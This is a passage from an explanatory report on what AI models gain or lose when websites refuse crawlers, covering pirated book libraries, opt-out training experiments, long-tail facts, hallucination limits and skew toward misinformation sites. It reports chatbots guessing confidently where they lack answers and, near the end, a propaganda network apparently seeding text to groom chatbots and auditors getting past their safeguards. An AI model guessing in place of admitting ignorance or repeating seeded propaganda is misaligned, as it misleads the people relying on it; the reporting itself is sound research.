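Common Crawl replied on its blog that it had not misled publishers. It said that CCBot collects only publicly accessible pages, does not log in and does not evade restrictions. Both accounts of how CCBot gets the articles can be true. If a server sends the whole article to every visitor, CCBot can collect it without evading any restrictions, even though the publisher meant to charge for it. The disagreement over deletions is harder to reconcile, and it matters more to publishers who allowed crawling and later changed their minds.

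This route does not work if the publisher keeps the full text on the server until a subscriber logs in, as many journals do. Common Crawl would probably miss the paper on cracked harmonium reeds, but a developer could get it in other ways.

### Pirated libraries and paid licences

Pirated libraries let developers get text without crawling the web or paying for it. The best evidence that large companies used these libraries comes from two American lawsuits by authors, because the courts could require the companies to hand over internal records.

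In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. At least five million came from the website Library Genesis, at least two million from another site, Pirate Library Mirror, and nearly 200,000 from a dataset called Books3. Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement covering about 480,000 works. That figure is far below seven million largely because the downloads included duplicates and books that did not qualify for the settlement.

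The case establishes what Anthropic downloaded more clearly than what it trained its products on. Alsup's ruling describes the company choosing sets of books from its library to train models. When it settled, Anthropic said it had not used the pirated works to build any publicly released model.

According to the record in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Meta had downloaded books from LibGen and other pirated libraries and used them to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training because the 13 authors who sued had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. Lee and colleagues observe that the use of pirated sources remained contentious in both cases after the rulings on training.

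These findings concern books. LibGen also offers millions of journal articles, which could include the one on harmonium reeds, but neither ruling established how many articles a model had learned from. Pirated libraries don't collect text that nobody has published, such as private chats or the posts of a small forum.

Developers can legally get paywalled text by buying a licence. Academic publishers including Wiley and Taylor & Francis have sold AI companies access to their books and journals. Reddit bars most crawlers but has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. Anyone surveying robots.txt files would count Reddit as withheld, although at least two large developers have its text. Reddit's users did not negotiate those deals, so a licence can also give developers a community's writing without the community making that decision.

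### Which communities leak most

How much withheld text leaks depends mainly on how long it was public and how many people had a reason to copy it. The estimates below are judgements based on those routes, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Withheld text | Likeliest routes | How much probably reaches models |
|---|---|---|
| Major newspapers | Old captures, republication, weak paywalls, licences | A great deal |
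| Commercial books and journals | Pirated libraries, licences | A great deal, but it varies by developer |
| Large fan-fiction archives | Old captures, bulk copying by users | Much of the older work, less of the new |
| Public fediverse posts | Copies on other servers | A substantial but unknown share |
| Small forums that now refuse crawlers | Old captures | Some older threads, few new ones |
| Gemini and Gopher pages | Web proxies, mirrors, public datasets | Little, except for pages that also appear on the web |
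| Invitation-only chats and restricted community archives | A member copying the text elsewhere | Hardly any |

Newspaper text is among the hardest to keep out of a model, even though newspapers complain the most about AI training and have the most lawyers. Conversations in a private WeChat group stay out almost completely because outsiders can't read them.

The small forum's older threads may already be in many models, but few copies of its new ones will exist if it keeps refusing crawlers. A model could have the forum's advice about bellows from 2015 and miss a correction that a member posted last year. Te Hiku's interviews with elders are different because the broadcaster controlled access to them from the start. Common Crawl has no old captures of recordings that were never on a public page, and other websites have no copies to republish.

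## What do models fail to learn when sites withhold text?

Some withheld text never reaches a model by any route. Researchers can measure what a model fails to learn as a result by training two models, one with the sites that opted out and one without them, and giving both the same tests.

### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind. They call the difference in scores the data compliance gap:

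data compliance gap = score with everything collected − score with the compliant corpus

The compliant corpus is what remains after the developer removes every site that opted out. A positive gap means the model did worse without those sites. The size of the gap depends on the test, the model's size and how long the model trains.

The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. They trained each one from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The first model's training data came from the whole corpus. The second model's data excluded the 8% of tokens from sites that had opted out by January 2025. The third model's data also excluded 1,158 listed news sites, which removed about another 4%. Permitted text replaced the excluded text, so every model still trained on the same number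 of tokens.

| Training text | Average of ten general tests | Average without WinoGrande | Questions from New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 41.4 | 28.9 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 41.1 | 27.5 |
| Also without the listed news sites | 42.6 | 41.4 | 27.3 |

On the general tests the gap was 42.5 − 42.8 = −0.3 points, so the model without the opted-out sites did slightly better. The experiment can't distinguish a gap this small from zero, so the result doesn't mean the missing text was harmful. The direction of the gap also depends on one of the ten tests, WinoGrande, in which a model picks which of two nouns a pronoun refers to and random guessing would score 50%. The first two models scored 52.2 and 57.5 on it. Without that test, as in the third column, the gap is 0.3 points in the other direction.

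Some of the other tests were too hard for models of this size, so scores had little room to fall. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, the first two models scored 20.8 and 20.2, about what guessing would give. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, both scored 32.0.

The team also tested the models on a set of factual questions called Pinocchio. The compliant model did noticeably worse in two categories: facts from tables and lists, and false claims written to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables are common on the scientific and medical sites that opted out, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They did not test either explanation. The gaps on Pinocchio shrank when the models trained for longer.

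The New York Times questions come closest to testing what a model fails to learn when one publisher is absent. A larger language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote 1,000 four-option questions from the newspaper's articles. The model trained on everything got 28.9% right and the compliant model got 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions. Guessing would get 25%. Chance alone can easily move a score by a point or more on a test of this length, so the difference, though in the expected direction, is weak evidence of a loss.

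More training on permitted text made a larger difference than including the newspaper did. A compliant model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2%, beating the model trained on everything for a much shorter time. DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of its own questions without seeing the articles, and GPT-4o answered 89.8%. A large model can evidently get most of these answers from other text or work them out from the options.

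The short runs were poorly suited to detecting the loss of rare facts. A run of 100 billion tokens covers about 2% of the compliant corpus, which held 4.5 trillion. If the sampling was even, a page that appears once in the corpus had about a 2% chance of being included in the run, so removing it would usually not have changed the training data.

Both corpora came from Common Crawl, so even the "everything" model lacked Gemini capsules, Discord servers and forums that had always blocked Common Crawl's crawler. The data compliance gap measures what models lose when sites refuse after a crawler has collected them. Removing those sites raised the share of personal blogs in the corpus.

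### Returning the withheld text late in training

Training two models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues also used a method that needs less. They took a model that had nearly finished training without opted-out sites, then added back the opted-out sites on one subject for the final stage. In the longer version, the model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens before the final stage and 100 billion during it.

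They tried this with three groups of sites. Ten news sites supplied about 1 billion tokens, nine medical sites about 10 billion, and six sites about mathematics and science about 1.4 billion. Only the medical sites produced a consistent gain:

| Test | Compliant text only | With medical sites added back |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, after 100 billion tokens in all | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| PubMedQA, after 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 63.0 |
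| Pinocchio's health and science questions, after 100 billion | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Pinocchio's health and science questions, after 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 46.9 |

PubMedQA tests how well a model answers questions about the findings of biomedical papers. Its usual test set has 500 questions, so the rise from 61.4 to 63.0 is eight more correct answers. Adding news or mathematics instead moved that score by only 0.2 points, which makes the medical gain more believable. But in the short training run, adding medical sites raised the score on questions about changes to Wikipedia articles by 1.3 points, slightly more than adding news did. Medical sites have little to do with those questions, so a change of that size can be noise.

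The comparison between subjects isn't quite fair either, because the team added each group in proportion to its natural share of the corpus. A final stage of 100 billion tokens would contain roughly 220 million tokens from the medical sites but only about 22 million from the news sites. Medicine may have shown a gain partly because the model saw ten times as much medical text as news text.

Another limitation is that the method measures what a model gains from seeing medical sites at the end of training. A model that had those sites mixed in from the beginning might gain more or less. Developers gradually reduce the size of each adjustment to the model during the final stage, and they often save their best text for it because what a model sees then can have a large effect on its scores. Fan and colleagues describe the method as an approximation, and their paper has no medical comparison between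 models trained from scratch for 1.7 trillion tokens.

Opt-outs have also spread since January 2025. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) sampled pages in FineWeb-Edu from the million most popular domains. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had barred Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with Fan's 8%, because popular sites refuse more often, but repeating the experiment today would probably remove more text.

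The same paper tested for a decline in quality and found none. The share of FineWeb that passed the filter for educational text rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. That filter scores whether a page reads like useful teaching material, so it would give the same score to two good pages about bellows even if only one contained the repair that works.

### Larger models trained on permitted text

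Apertus, a family of Swiss models, applied the same kind of filter at a much larger scale. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team removed text from sites that had opted out by January 2025, including pages crawled as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest.

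The Apertus team reports that its model comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, and in several settings outperforms models whose developers don't release their training data. So a developer can respect opt-outs and still build a large, competitive model. But nobody trained a second Apertus with the removed text included, so its data compliance gap, the difference in performance due to leaving that text out, is unknown. The team also changed the training method to stop the model from reciting its sources, and used an unusually large share of non-English text. Either choice could affect its scores.

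The filter covered large sites better than small ones. The team checked robots.txt for the million English domains that supplied the most text and for the million largest in other languages. If the harmonium forum was too small to make either list, its pages stayed in the data even if its robots.txt disallowed crawling.

Later developers have adopted stricter rules. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes a mainly Polish and English model whose training data excludes any source that reserves its rights in robots.txt, in a page's tags or in its terms of service. If a source objects after collection, the team removes its text from future versions. These rules would catch many of the refusals that robots.txt misses, but the paper doesn't include a matched model trained with the excluded sources.

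A more demanding approach is to use only text that is openly licensed or out of copyright. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text in *The Common Pile v0.1*, including research papers, court opinions, old books, code and some web pages. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

A site can refuse AI crawlers and still publish its text under an open licence. Fan and colleagues removed Stack Exchange because it refuses AI crawlers, but the Common Pile includes it because its users' answers carry an open licence and anyone can download them in bulk. The Common Pile leaves out most ordinary websites because they have no open licence, even though they have never refused a crawler.

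The smaller Comma model beat older models of the same size and training length, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on MMLU and school science questions, but worse on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which covers practical tasks with physical objects.

Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern in a more controlled comparison of small models trained identically on different corpora. The model trained on their open text corpus, the Common Pile, did best on the two academic tests but significantly worse than the FineWeb model on everyday reasoning. They cite research that found scores on HellaSwag, an everyday reasoning test, depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little text of those kinds.

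This is the best available evidence that informal writing teaches a model something that papers and encyclopedias do not. However, it concerns informal writing in general, not any particular community's knowledge. A model could learn how people usually go about a repair from a thousand hobby blogs, even if one forum were missing.

Permitted text may also run short. To train the larger Comma model, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher on most tests. The two models' training differed too much to tell how much of Qwen3's lead came from text that Comma lacked.

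### Removing a whole subject

When a site opts out of crawls, other sites often still cover the same subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the subject itself is removed. They wanted to build models that lacked knowledge of biology relevant to weapons, so they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the full and the filtered text, using the same number of tokens for each.

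| Test | Full text | Filtered text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed subject | 43.55 | 33.87 | −9.68 |
| MMLU | 45.70 | 44.74 | −0.96 |
| PIQA | 76.55 | 76.66 | +0.11 |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 51.87 | 54.10 | +2.23 |
| HellaSwag | 55.22 | 55.84 | +0.62 |

The filtered model averaged 57.8 on the four general tests, compared with 57.3 for the full model. On the test of the removed subject, where guessing would score 25%, the full model scored 18.55 points above chance and the filtered model 8.87, a drop of about half. Anyone who looked only at the general average would have concluded that the filter did no harm.

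To check that this loss was real, the team left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also gave both models extra practice with multiple-choice questions, which raised both scores by about two points and left the gap between them almost unchanged. The filtered model could use a passage containing the answer when given one, so it lacked the facts but could still understand text about the subject.

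Fan and colleagues removed a similar share of their corpus, 8% of the tokens, and found almost no effect on general scores. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that the amount of missing text matters less than whether the remaining text covers the same subjects. If the only forum for harmonium repairers opts out, the result for harmonium repair could look more like the first row of the table.

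### Facts that few documents state

The number of documents that state a fact has a large effect on whether a model can recall it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this by counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. In a sample they read, only a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

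BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the model's lower accuracy on those questions wasn't simply because they were harder.

To check that the documents caused the difference, the team retrained a smaller model without any of the relevant documents for some of the questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had only a few, because the model had not learned those answers even with the documents. Small models are therefore poorly suited to measuring the loss of rare facts, which is another reason for caution about the 1.5-billion-parameter results.

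The models in that study are now very old, and current ones recall far more, but the pattern has held up in later work. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 both became less accurate as questions moved from popular subjects to obscure ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the research since then and explains why. Each time a fact appears in training, it shifts the model's parameters slightly. A common fact shifts them in the same direction repeatedly, while later text can easily undo the effect of a fact that appears once.

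Suppose that the harmonium forum decides to refuse crawlers, and that three facts have different amounts of support in a corpus. To get rough recall rates, draw a straight line through BLOOM's two results, which adds 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents:

| Fact | Documents | Rough recall | Left after the forum refuses | Rough recall then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glue that one maker used on its bellows | 1, on the forum | 15% | 0 | Only a lucky guess |
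| The founder of a small harmonium factory | 10, of which 7 on the forum | 25% | 3 | 20% |
| Alexandre Debain's patent on the harmonium | 1,000, of which 7 on the forum | 45% | 993 | 45% |

The percentages would be higher for a current model, and the figure for a single document is extrapolated beyond the data, but the order should be the same. If the forum withholds its text, a model can't learn the first fact, is somewhat less likely to learn the second, and is just as likely to learn the famous one.

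This loss would barely change an average score. If a test of 1,000 questions included five facts that only the forum had, the model would have answered 15% of those five correctly before the refusal, or 0.75 on average, and almost none afterwards. Its score would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A general test would probably include none of those facts, because test writers would also need a source for them.

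Refusals also apply to whole sites, which can remove most copies of a fact at once. If 8% of documents disappeared at random, a fact that appeared in 10 documents would lose all of them about once in 93 billion cases (0.08^10). But when one owner controls most of the copies, a single decision can remove nearly all of them.

Collecting more of the same kind of text may not help much, because a fact that is scarce in one large crawl is likely to be scarce in another. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training corpora that different teams had built in different ways, and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them. The rank correlations between the fact counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order.

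### Why facts seen once lead to errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often a model will make things up, based on the facts that appear only once in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that answer questions and can say that they don't know.

The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a rule. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model (one not yet tuned to behave as an assistant) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

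The reasoning relies on an old result in statistics. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern birthdays that the sample doesn't contain. A well-trained base model reproduces the overall pattern of its text, so it will produce birthdays for people whose birthdays are missing about as often as real text does. But it can't tell the right date from the other 364, so nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong.

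Kalai and colleagues reach the same limit by comparing two tasks: producing a statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that

error rate when producing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid statements ÷ invalid statements) − calibration error

Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and it is usually small in a base model. For birthdays, the middle term is also small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements should therefore produce false ones at least about 20% of the time.

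Opt-outs can raise or lower this limit. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements, 200 of which are one-offs. A site then opts out, removing 100 of those one-offs and one copy of each of 150 birthdays that had appeared twice. Of the 750 statements left, 250 are one-offs (200 − 100 + 150), so the limit rises from 20% to 33%.

If the site had withheld only the 100 one-offs, the limit would have fallen to 11% (100 ÷ 900), even though the model would have lost 100 birthdays. The limit describes errors only on the kinds of people the remaining text is about, so it doesn't measure the loss of a community that has disappeared from the text altogether.

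Some facts are exempt from the limit because they follow from rules. Even if no document said so about harmoniums, a model that has learned some acoustics could work out that a longer reed sounds a lower note, all else being equal, but it couldn't work out which glue a particular factory used. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) stresses this distinction and cites 2026 simulations by Miao and Kearns in which models made up more when more of their training facts were one-offs. When a small community withholds its text, the loss probably falls more on arbitrary facts: names, dates, part numbers, and what happened when somebody tried something.

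### What a model answers when a fact is missing

A language model may guess a birthday it doesn't know, where a person would usually admit not knowing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Most tests that developers use give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 25% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.25 points and declining scores zero, so tuning a model to do well on these tests teaches it to guess. If the tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and guessing would score better than declining only when the model was more than 50% sure.

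AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses that penalty. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain, it asks 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them that declining is better than being wrong. The firm also reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, which it calls the hallucination rate:

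hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 30 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines 25, its rate is the 30 wrong answers divided by the 60 questions it didn't get fully right, or 50%.

In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%. GPT-5 guessed on 81% of the questions it didn't get right, and Grok 4 on 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% right but guessed on just 26% of the other questions.

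Models have since learned more of the answers. GPT-5.5 had the best score Artificial Analysis listed earlier in 2026, with 57% correct, and a later ranking put Claude Fable 5.1 first with 67%. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' overall scores, so results from before and after aren't directly comparable.

Guessing rates have also changed. Grok 4's was 64%, while Grok 4.20, from the same developer, had the lowest rate in the earlier 2026 ranking, at 17%. Developers therefore seem to have some control over what a model does when it lacks an answer.

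A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can hardly have known many of the answers, had a rate of 1%, one of the lowest the firm recorded in 2026. It must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer.

When a model lacks a rare fact, it tends to fall back on whatever is common in similar text, which Badhe and colleagues describe as a typical failure. If a forum's advice on repairing harmoniums is missing from the training data, a model that declines to answer sends the person to look elsewhere, but one that guesses might recommend a glue that works on accordions. The guess reads fluently and may be correct for most instruments, so only somebody who already knows the subject is likely to notice the mistake.

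### Knowledge that only closed communities hold

No published study appears to have tested whether models lack knowledge that exists only in communities that avoid crawlers, for example by writing questions from Gemini journals, private Discord servers or a members-only forum and checking which models can answer them. Fan and colleagues tested models on general knowledge, medicine, science and a newspaper's reporting, which other sites repeat. O'Brien and colleagues removed a scientific subject from the training data, but that subject is well documented in public.

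Standard tests are unlikely to reveal the loss unless they are designed to. Jackson and colleagues drew their questions from authoritative published sources. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, which is a widely used kind of test, went further and dropped every question whose source was a site that had opted out of AI use by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. That removed 809 of the 2,664 questions then in the set, or 30.4%. The reason was respect for the publishers, but the paper also notes that the answers to such niche questions might be found on very few websites. The removed questions were therefore some of the most useful for measuring what models fail to learn because of opt-outs.

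A model can't recall an arbitrary fact that was in none of its training text. Nobody has measured how many such facts these communities hold, how many have been copied elsewhere, or how often anyone asks a model about them. The loss could be trivial if members of a repair forum have also written repair manuals. But if the forum is the only place where people record which repairs failed after five years, the loss could be serious for the few people who need to know.

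A proper test would use questions that members of a community wrote from their own archive. Researchers would search the open web for each answer and discard any question whose answer they found. They would then compare two models that differed only in whether their training text included the archive, both large enough to learn a fact from a handful of documents. The community would have to let a developer train on the text it had withheld, at least for the experiment.

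Publishing the questions and answers would also put some of that knowledge on the open web, where the next crawl could collect it. A hobby forum might accept this, but researchers could not even write the questions for an archive like the Warumungu recordings, which are closed to outsiders by custom.

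## How does uneven refusal tilt the text that remains?

When a site refuses AI training, every site that stays open makes up a slightly larger share of the remaining text. If the refusing sites were much like the others, the mixture would hardly change. Coverage bias arises when the missing text differs systematically from the text that remains. The best-documented case for web text is the reliability of news.

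### Reputable news and misinformation

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared how 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites treat AI crawlers. They took both lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for accuracy and political bias. The reputable sites had high ratings for factual reporting and credibility. The misinformation sites had low ratings for both, and Media Bias/Fact Check had labelled them as questionable or as sources of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The researchers fetched each site's robots.txt and checked whether it barred any of 63 AI crawlers from the whole site.

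Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

Most of the gap between reputable and misinformation sites appeared within a few months. Copies of their robots.txt files in the Internet Archive show that 23% of reputable sites refused an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the whole period, the share of misinformation sites that did so rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%.

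Popular sites refuse more often, so reputable sites might refuse more only because they are more popular. To check, the team compared the popularity rankings of the refusing sites in each group. The two groups looked similar down to about the 10,000th rank and then diverged, which led the team to conclude that popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. The check is crude because it doesn't compare refusal rates among equally popular sites. Popularity probably explains some of the gap, since four of the 14 working misinformation sites in the world's top 10,000 refused an AI crawler (29%), compared with 7% of all working misinformation sites. The study didn't examine whether a site's size or how it makes money explains the rest.

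The gap was much smaller when Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used a method much like that of Liu and colleagues to test whether sites refused to send a crawler their pages. In this test, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot, while 18.0% and 10.2% blocked an older name, Anthropic-AI. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both names, only one also refused both in robots.txt. Counts based on robots.txt therefore make misinformation sites look more open than they are. The test can't show whether the site owners or their hosting companies set up these blocks.

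### How much the mixture changes

The study's counts are enough to work out how refusals could change a collection of news. When the team visited, 3,299 reputable sites and 672 misinformation sites were working, so misinformation sites made up 672 of 3,971, or 17%. Suppose a developer drops every site that refuses any AI crawler, which removes 1,908 reputable sites and 45 misinformation sites. That leaves 1,391 and 627, and the misinformation share becomes

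627 ÷ (1,391 + 627) = 31%

This is an upper-end illustration, because no single crawler is refused by all of those sites. The refusal rates for individual crawlers in May 2025 give lower shares:

| Sites dropped | Reputable sites left | Misinformation sites left | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,299 | 672 | 17% |
| Those refusing CCBot | about 1,760 | about 660 | 27% |
| Those refusing GPTBot | about 1,630 | about 650 | 28% |
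| Those refusing any AI crawler | 1,391 | 627 | 31% |

The table covers only robots.txt. For ClaudeBot, adding the sites that block its requests would put the share between roughly 20% and 30%, depending on how many of those sites also disallow it in robots.txt.

The figures also count sites, while a model learns from tokens. If the average reputable site had ten times as much text as the average misinformation site, the refusals would still roughly double misinformation's share of the text, but from a much lower starting point, raising it from 2.0% to 4.3%. Old captures and republished articles would reduce the change further, and may also be one reason removing news sites barely affected models' test scores.

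Across the web as a whole, the mix of sites changes less. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites refused GPTBot, but only 4.0% of shopping sites did. Shopping sites make up 18.6% of that million, and dropping every site that refuses GPTBot would raise their share to about 20%.

### Why more text does not remove the bias

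It seems natural to expect that a large enough corpus will even out such distortions. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it doesn't. The difference between the average of a collection and the average of everything it was meant to represent is always

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

- ρ is the correlation between having a trait and being included in the collection. It is zero if inclusion has nothing to do with the trait.
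- f is the share of the whole that the collection includes.
- σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which measures how much it varies across the whole.

In the news example, the trait is being a misinformation site. The collection includes 2,018 of 3,971 sites, so f is 0.508 and the middle term is 0.98. For a trait that 17% of sites have, σ is √(0.17 × 0.83), or about 0.375. The error is the rise from 17% to 31%, about 14 percentage points. The correlation must therefore be about 0.38:

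0.38 × 0.98 × 0.375 = 0.14

The number of sites enters the formula only through f. If the web had twice as many sites of each kind and they refused at the same rates, the developer would collect twice as many sites and misinformation would still make up 31%. More text reduces the error only if it includes more of what was missing or weakens the link between the trait and refusal.

If the developer had picked 2,018 of the 3,971 sites at random, the misinformation share would typically have been off by about 0.6 points. By Meng's formula for comparing nonrandom and random samples, the 2,018 sites that didn't refuse are about as good a guide to that share as seven sites picked at random.

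A similar loss has occurred in practice. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey that reached about 250,000 Facebook users a week. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of American adults who had received a Covid vaccine by 17 percentage points, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people stayed close to the official figure. The Facebook survey was no more accurate on this question than a random sample of 10 people, but its size gave it a tiny margin of error, which made it look extremely precise.

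Developers can't find ρ from their corpus alone, because it contains only the sites that stayed. They need outside information about the missing sites, such as the lists that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used.

The correlation is also specific to one trait. Refusal may correlate strongly with accuracy but not with spelling, so the same corpus could be a poor guide to news and an excellent guide to English grammar. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, argues that no single number can summarise whether a survey suits every purpose. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.38, which describes the mix of sites. A model doesn't simply average its training text.

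### The political lean of sites that refuse

Refusal also varies with an outlet's politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated neutral, 58.0% refused GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of those on the left and 4.1% of those on the right.

These rates don't separate political lean from reliability. In the same data, 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. If many right-leaning outlets were also rated low, that could explain part of their low refusal rate. The paper doesn't compare outlets that differ in politics but have the same rating for factual reporting. Its labels also come from the same organisation as those in the misinformation study, so any errors in the ratings would affect both studies.

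A second measure avoids those labels. Earlier researchers had matched Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and scored websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked about 15,200 of these sites:

| Who shared the site | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Mostly Democrats | 7.3% |
| A more even mix | 18.5% |
| Mostly Republicans | 7.0% |

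On this measure, the difference between left and right almost disappears, but sites in the middle still differ from those at either end. The evidence that sites with mixed audiences refuse more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that the left refuses more often than the right. The gap between sites with mixed and one-sided audiences also seems to be recent. In September 2022, before the dispute over AI training, they blocked Common Crawl's crawler at nearly the same rates, 2.6% and 3.0%.

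Training text has shifted slightly in the direction we would expect from these figures. In FineWeb, the share of tokens from sites with strongly one-sided audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. The paper's discussion section gives much larger increases that don't match its results, so the smaller figures are safer to use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused the rise. The period begins three years before GPTBot appeared, and partisan sites may have published more.

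To see what kind of text this adds, they looked for pairs of words that occur together unusually often on partisan sites. These included "climate" and "change", and "workers" and "union", on the left, and "Jesus" and "God", and "pro" and "life", on the right. Such pairs show which subjects take up more of the text, but are weak evidence about whether a model's opinions would change.

### Data voids

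A small change in the overall mixture can matter a great deal on a subject that few reliable sites cover. In 2019, Golebiewski and boyd called such subjects data voids. They were writing about search engines, where other material dominates the results when little reliable text exists. A chatbot that searches the web before answering has the same problem.

Refusals could create a void or make one worse. Suppose that only two reputable sites have debunked a rumour, and each independently has a 60% chance of refusing a crawler. The chance that both refuse is 0.6², or 36%, and the crawler would then find only pages that repeat the rumour. If ten sites had debunked it, the chance that all ten refuse would be 0.6%. Real sites don't decide independently, because one newspaper chain can block crawlers from dozens of sites at once, so the chance of losing every debunking is probably higher than these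 figures.

The same could happen when a chatbot fetches pages to answer a question. By May 2025 about 45% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file refused ChatGPT's page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. No published study appears to have tested whether refusals have made data voids more common.

### Planted text or missing text?

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether data voids explain why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. The dispute began in March with *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The audit concerned the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors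 a day, which suggests that human readers weren't the main target. The audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and found that they repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately feeding propaganda to AI systems, a tactic that others call LLM grooming.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard hadn't published all its questions, had chosen obscure ones to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In April 2025, they ran their own test from Manchester and Bern. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, in four separate sessions per chatbot in each city, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site,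 four of them to support a false claim.

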